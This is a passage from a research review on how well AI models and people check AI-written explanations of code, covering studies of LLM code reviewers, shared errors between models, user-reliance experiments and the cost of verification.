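In the full test with 48 APIs, 38 wrong statements remained. The researchers traced 14 to misread forum answers and 5 to answers that were themselves wrong. The other 19, such as a claim that Java's `LinkedList` has a `delete()` method, had no source. At least some of these probably got through because GPT-4o added them after the check. In the fourth step, it filled gaps from memory when the forum had little about an API. A check like this should therefore come after all the rewriting.

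The same question could help with explanations of software. A user could start a new conversation, paste the code and one sentence from the explanation, and ask whether the code supports the sentence. If the sentence is "`clean` leaves only digits" and the pasted code calls `clean` without defining it, the right answer is no, and a model can work that out from the pasted code alone. This would show the user an assumption that the explanation left unstated, but nobody seems to have tested it on explanations of existing software.

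### Asking whether code meets its requirements

Judging whether a program does what it should is harder for a model. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models couldn't run any code. Jin and Chen used three prompts. In the first they asked only for a yes or no, in the second they also asked for an explanation, and in the third they asked for both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

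The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

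All five models rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones with the most elaborate prompt than with the simplest. The share of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, a very small gain, while it rejected almost three times as many correct programs.

This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that models list assumptions better if they reason first. But in the most elaborate prompt, the models had to answer yes or no before they explained anything, so the explanation couldn't inform the answer. The prompt also described only what to do after a "no", which may have made that answer seem expected.

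The effect may also be much weaker in newer models, since it was very small in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the November 2026 study described earlier.

A second model's objection to an explanation also needs checking, because the second model can make assumptions too. When the models rejected correct programs, 48% of their 4,190 explanations claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, and 13% claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" instead of "at most".

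Some explanations contradicted the model's own verdict. GPT-4o did this in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it mostly accepted a program while arguing that the program was wrong. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, they described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time but identified the type of fault only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

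Jin and Chen suggest asking the model to quote the requirement the program violates and give an input that shows the problem. They didn't test this, but it seems sensible, because a user can check a quotation and an input much more easily than a verdict.

When a model rejects a program as faulty, a filter can run both the original and the model's corrected version. If the original passes the tests and the correction changes nothing, the filter reverses the rejection. In a separate run on HumanEval, the filter reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. However, the filter doesn't help anyone who can't run the program.

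### Two models with the same blind spot

If one model's check is unreliable, a user might ask a second model and trust the answer when both agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine when this goes wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

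p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If ρ is 0.36, this happens 4.2% of the time, and if they make the same errors, 10%.

The researchers tested 15 open models on simple claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Half of the claims in such a test are false by design, so the share would be lower for a mostly accurate explanation.

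Choosing a second model from a different developer helped only a little in one test, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. In the example above, that difference would reduce shared errors only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the test, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but they rose slightly when the internal activity was read another way. Choosing a more accurate second model would usually help more than choosing one only because it comes from a different developer.

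Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. The reasons aren't well understood. Possible causes listed in the paper include shared expectations from training and unwritten conventions, but its data couldn't separate them.

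Models may also agree on a wrong explanation of software simply because they were given the same incomplete code. If two models receive only the same three lines of `check_phone`, neither has the value of `MAX_LEN`. Both have probably learned that phone numbers have at most 15 digits, so both may answer 15. Their agreement is good evidence that 15 is a typical limit but very weak evidence of the value in this shop's settings file. Giving one model the settings file would be more useful than asking a third model about the same code.

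Disagreement between two models is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. A user can also check a single model for contradictions by asking about opposite claims in separate conversations, such as "the function accepts a plus sign followed by 15 digits" and "the function rejects a plus sign followed by 15 digits". If the model agrees with both, it has made an error. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models shared, without knowing the right answers. The pairs exposed 30% to 78% of these errors, depending on the test. They missed the rest because both models consistently chose the wrong claim.

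### Which check for which assumption?

No study seems to have compared these checks on the same explanations, so the table is based on what each check can reveal. It includes running the program where that is the best option.

| Kind of assumption | Example | What to check first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Dates are day-first | Real data with a day above 12, or the code that reads the date | A date such as 03/04/2026 fits both orders |
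| Unit | A megabyte is 1,000,000 bytes | The number that the code divides by | Another function may have converted the value already |
| Range | `MIN_LEN` is 7 | The file that sets the value | The web form may have a stricter limit |
| Error handling | An invalid date causes an error message | An invalid input, on a copy of the program | The real system may handle the error elsewhere |
| External rule | The email checker follows RFC 5322 | The text of the standard, then an input that a simpler rule would treat differently | The program may depart from other parts of the standard |

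Error handling is the hardest of these to check by reading, because the code that deals with a bad input is often in a different function from the one that receives it. The table omits entity tracing because all five examples could be wrong without containing an invented name. Entity tracing is better suited to finding invented functions or settings, and a text search often finds those just as well. A second model can help with every row if the user asks it where to look, for example which file sets `MIN_LEN` or which section of RFC 5322 covers dots, and then opens that file or section.

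## Do people notice wrong assumptions, and what helps them?

Users usually check an explanation only if something about it makes them suspicious. No experiment seems to have measured how many people notice when an explanation of unfamiliar software is based on a wrong assumption. Researchers have run similar experiments with answers to general questions, data analyses and statements about code. People missed many of the errors, and explanations often made them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

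### Answers to general questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

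| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and sources, people agreed with it almost as often as when it had neither.

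The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. People would probably reject more errors on easier questions. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, 65.3% wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when the answer came with an explanation. This could be a serious drawback for explanations of software, because asking a question such as "Where is that limit set?" is one of the easiest ways to uncover an assumption.

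Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. So visible contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but most still accepted them. This is consistent with the neutral correctness ratings that software professionals gave GPT-4.1's year-length claim. The contradictions occurred by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

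Sources helped most when people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and might have done better anyway.

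In a smaller study of 16 people using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues saw a participant catch a wrong assumption. The question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources and corrected it. A wrong `MAX_LEN` is a similar error, since the reasoning can be fine while one number is wrong.

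*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also reports that a model's reasoning can mislead people. When the model was wrong, showing people its judgment, evidence and reasoning more than halved their odds of labelling an item correctly, compared with no help. Showing the judgment alone had no statistically significant effect.

### Business users and data analyses

Many people who ask for explanations of software can't read code, so they have to judge the software from the explanation alone. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well ten marketing and sales professionals could do this. Llama 3.1 70B wrote code for eight analyses of a fictional company's sales and explained its methods and results. The researchers corrected the explanations where they didn't match the code, so the remaining flaws were in the approach.

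Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate each method in their own words, and the three best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, they didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

Several of the flaws were wrong or unstated assumptions by the earlier definition, although Virk and Liu don't use that term for them.

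| Task | What the analysis took for granted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best levels of advertising and other factors | The company should stay within the levels it has used before | Nobody |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Seasons play no part | Few |
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Testing $1,000 is enough | 5 of 10 |

The first two need no knowledge of statistics. A marketer surely knows that sales depend on the season and that a company can spend more on advertising than it has before. But the participants often failed to apply what they knew to an unfamiliar technical method. They were also better at criticising what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out.

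Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 more people using new explanations divided into clear steps. Half of the explanations each person saw also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps noticed that the analysis had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. But on four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

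Many of the alternatives were too technical for this audience, such as "Support Vector Regression" in place of another statistical model. The flaws that people found were mostly unrelated to the alternatives they had seen, so perhaps the alternatives just made them think harder. The groups were too small to settle this. If alternatives do help, "`clean` might keep a plus sign" would probably help a shop manager more than the name of a different algorithm, because the manager can tell what difference it would make.

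### Programmers and missing conditions

Programmers can compare an explanation with the code, but they miss a lot. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a model-written assertion about its output, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct.

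The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 either way. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returned the values that two lists have in common, listing each value once. According to an incorrect assertion about it, the result should repeat any shared value that the first list repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but under the assertion it should return [1, 1]. The assertion is correct as long as the first list has no duplicates, but that assumption is unstated. Only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion rejected it.

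Most of the assertions came with a comment that described them in ordinary language. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out or did both. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. The comments that left out a condition are the most relevant here:

| Comment | Correct judgments | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
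| None | 62.7% | 3.99 |
| Leaves out a condition | 54.3% | 4.25 |

The increase in confidence was statistically significant. Comments that left out a condition also led to significantly worse judgments than exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037), though the researchers don't report a significant difference between these comments and no comment. This is the closest evidence on how unstated assumptions affect readers, and it suggests that an incomplete description can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence is indirect because the comments described the assertions, not the functions. A p-value of 0.037 is also fairly weak evidence when a study makes several comparisons.

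Ten other programmers thought aloud while each judged five assertions. They did best when they could compare an assertion with the function's description piece by piece. One noticed, for example, that a requirement for whole numbers was missing. Intuition worked badly and played a part in 7 of the 11 wrong judgments. The programmers often looked for an input that would break an assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Looking for one before forming an opinion would probably work better.

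People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a general rule. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), users saw small tests and decided whether each should pass. One test checked that a function for finding the first missing number returned 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, and everyone who saw it answered correctly. Users of the paper's system were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly. However, if a user answers a test wrongly, the system discards every correct program.

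No study from 2026 appears to have tested professional developers on explanations of unfamiliar code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes close, but its participants received no explanations. The 35 students, academics and developers looked for mutations planted in short Java programs. They knew there were errors to find and had a description of what the code should do. They found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Explanations might have helped them find more of the changes, or might have persuaded them that the code was fine.

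### Showing people the assumptions

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) comes closest to testing assumption lists. Eighteen experienced data analysts used GPT-4 Turbo for six tasks that it always got wrong without help. They did two tasks with each of three systems. Two systems let them edit the model's assumptions, such as the format of a column. The third was an ordinary chat that displayed assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

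Participants felt more in control with the editable lists and found it easier to verify the results. One said that with the fixed list they would "just go with it". But the lists did not clearly help them find errors. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants declared a task finished while something was still wrong, and the researchers had to give a hint. They gave 13 hints with the ordinary chat and 10 and 8 with the other two systems, differences that could easily be due to chance.

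The study compared ways of presenting and editing assumptions. All three systems displayed them, so it can't show whether seeing a list is better than seeing none. One incident suggests that a list could help by putting assumptions next to the evidence needed to check them. A participant was looking for popular dramas with a single genre, and one system showed a count of the values in each column beside its assumptions. The participant noticed that some genres were "Unknown" and immediately changed the assumption about them.

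Another approach is to make users think about the assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to choose or write down an assumption behind a step in each plan. A second group considered what would happen if a step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

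The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than the group that considered changed steps but not significantly fewer than the group with no extra task. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than those with no extra task (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking people to look for assumptions, but their results don't show that this works better than giving them no extra task.

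No study seems to have tested whether a list of assumptions helps people find a wrong one in an explanation of existing software.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

An explanation can be persuasive without helping readers tell whether it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification helps readers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

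They measure it in two steps. First, a judge sees a question and an answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Then a judge decides again with the model's justification. This gives four groups of answers, and for each group the researchers calculate the share of correct judgments made with the justification:

| | First judgment was correct | First judgment was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | a | b |
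| The answer is wrong | c | d |

The score is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (a + b + c + d) / 4

A judge who believes every answer gets a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The same judge would have high ordinary accuracy if most answers were right, for example 90% if the model is right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models as judges. They also had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition-level maths questions, to see whether the models could stand in for people. The models agreed with the students moderately well (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Justifications didn't help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time without them and 80.9% with them.

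Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on maths and factual questions, from small ones such as OLMo2-7B to much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because judges found their wrong answers harder to spot. Training small models to give answers that people prefer also made some errors harder to detect. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to spot because these models get the easy questions right, so the errors that remain are subtler.

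They then had a model rewrite the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. The table shows how much the score changed.

| How the model rewrote the justification | Maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler, more formal or step-by-step wording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with other answers to the same question, with disagreements pointed out | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
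| Notes on doubtful claims from a stronger model that checked the facts | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Better wording didn't reliably help people notice wrong assumptions. Making a model sound less sure when its confidence was low didn't reliably help either, because its confidence often wasn't low when it was wrong. The methods that worked added information missing from the original justification, but the gains were modest.

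If Zhu and colleagues' result carries over to explanations of code, which they didn't test, rewriting "accepts 7 to 15 digits" more clearly won't help readers discover that the minimum is really 2. Adding the line from the settings file or the output of a real test run should help more. Comparing several answers would probably help mainly with mistakes about code the model can see.

### The cost of checking

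Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general account of when explanations help people make decisions. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone who gets an AI's answer and can't check it can accept it, ignore it or solve the whole problem alone.
2. Always accepting the AI's answers makes the person as accurate as the AI, and always ignoring them makes the person as accurate as before.
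3. To do better than both, the person has to recognise which of the AI's answers are wrong.
4. An explanation therefore improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answers easier to check.

Their main example is a maze. It can take a long time to find out whether there is a way through, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. This check works even if the drawing doesn't reflect how the AI found the path.

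If checking is perfect, even a poor AI can help. Suppose that an AI is right with probability a, and that a person working alone is right with probability h. If the person accepts only the AI's correct answers and solves the other problems alone, their combined accuracy is

a + (1 − a) · h

With a = 0.1 and h = 0.8, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, slightly better than the person alone.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, people with AI help also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

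Fok and Weld found this pattern by deciding for themselves which explanations allow checking, when they already knew the experiments' results. A stricter test would have had other people classify the explanations without knowing the results. Fok and Weld also acknowledge that an explanation can occasionally help by revealing an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, even if it doesn't show what the right answer is. But the person still has to solve the problem alone, and may reject a correct answer because the AI's reasoning was flawed.

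A bigger problem is that people may not check even when checking is easy. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, and most accepted explanations that contradicted themselves. Fok and Weld mention that people differ in how much they want to engage with explanations. So easy checking is probably necessary in many cases, but not enough.

People seem to prefer checks that take little effort. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025), 14 scientists described how they check model-written code. The most common method was to run it and look at the output. Some relied only on the model's own explanation, which takes even less effort but can repeat the original error. Most of the scientists were confident that they would catch mistakes, yet records of their work showed several cases where the model had introduced behaviour they hadn't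 intended.

For explanations of software, the argument suggests asking what each claim would take to check. Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance that the claim is wrong and L the loss if someone relies on it when it is. If the check always finds the error in time, it's worth doing when

c < p · L

If there is a 10% chance that the claim that `check_phone` accepts at most 15 digits is wrong, and an error would waste two hours of work, the expected loss is 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes. If the explanation gives the name of the settings file, the user can open it in a few seconds, so checking is worthwhile. Without the name, a user who doesn't know the project might search for longer than 12 minutes.

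A business rule can be much harder to check. Suppose a model explaining an invoicing program writes "business customers abroad pay no sales tax, assuming they have given a valid tax number". A programmer can find out fairly quickly whether the code works this way, but whether it should is a legal question that might take an accountant an hour to answer. With the same 10% chance of error, the hour is worth spending only if a mistake would cost more than ten hours of the accountant's work. A mistake could easily cost that much over a year's invoices, but not on a single one.

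A good explanation can also make this check easier by separating the two questions. It could identify the line of code that tests for a tax number, which the programmer can check, and put the legal assumption in one sentence for the accountant. The accountant would then only have to judge whether the rule is right, without reading any code.
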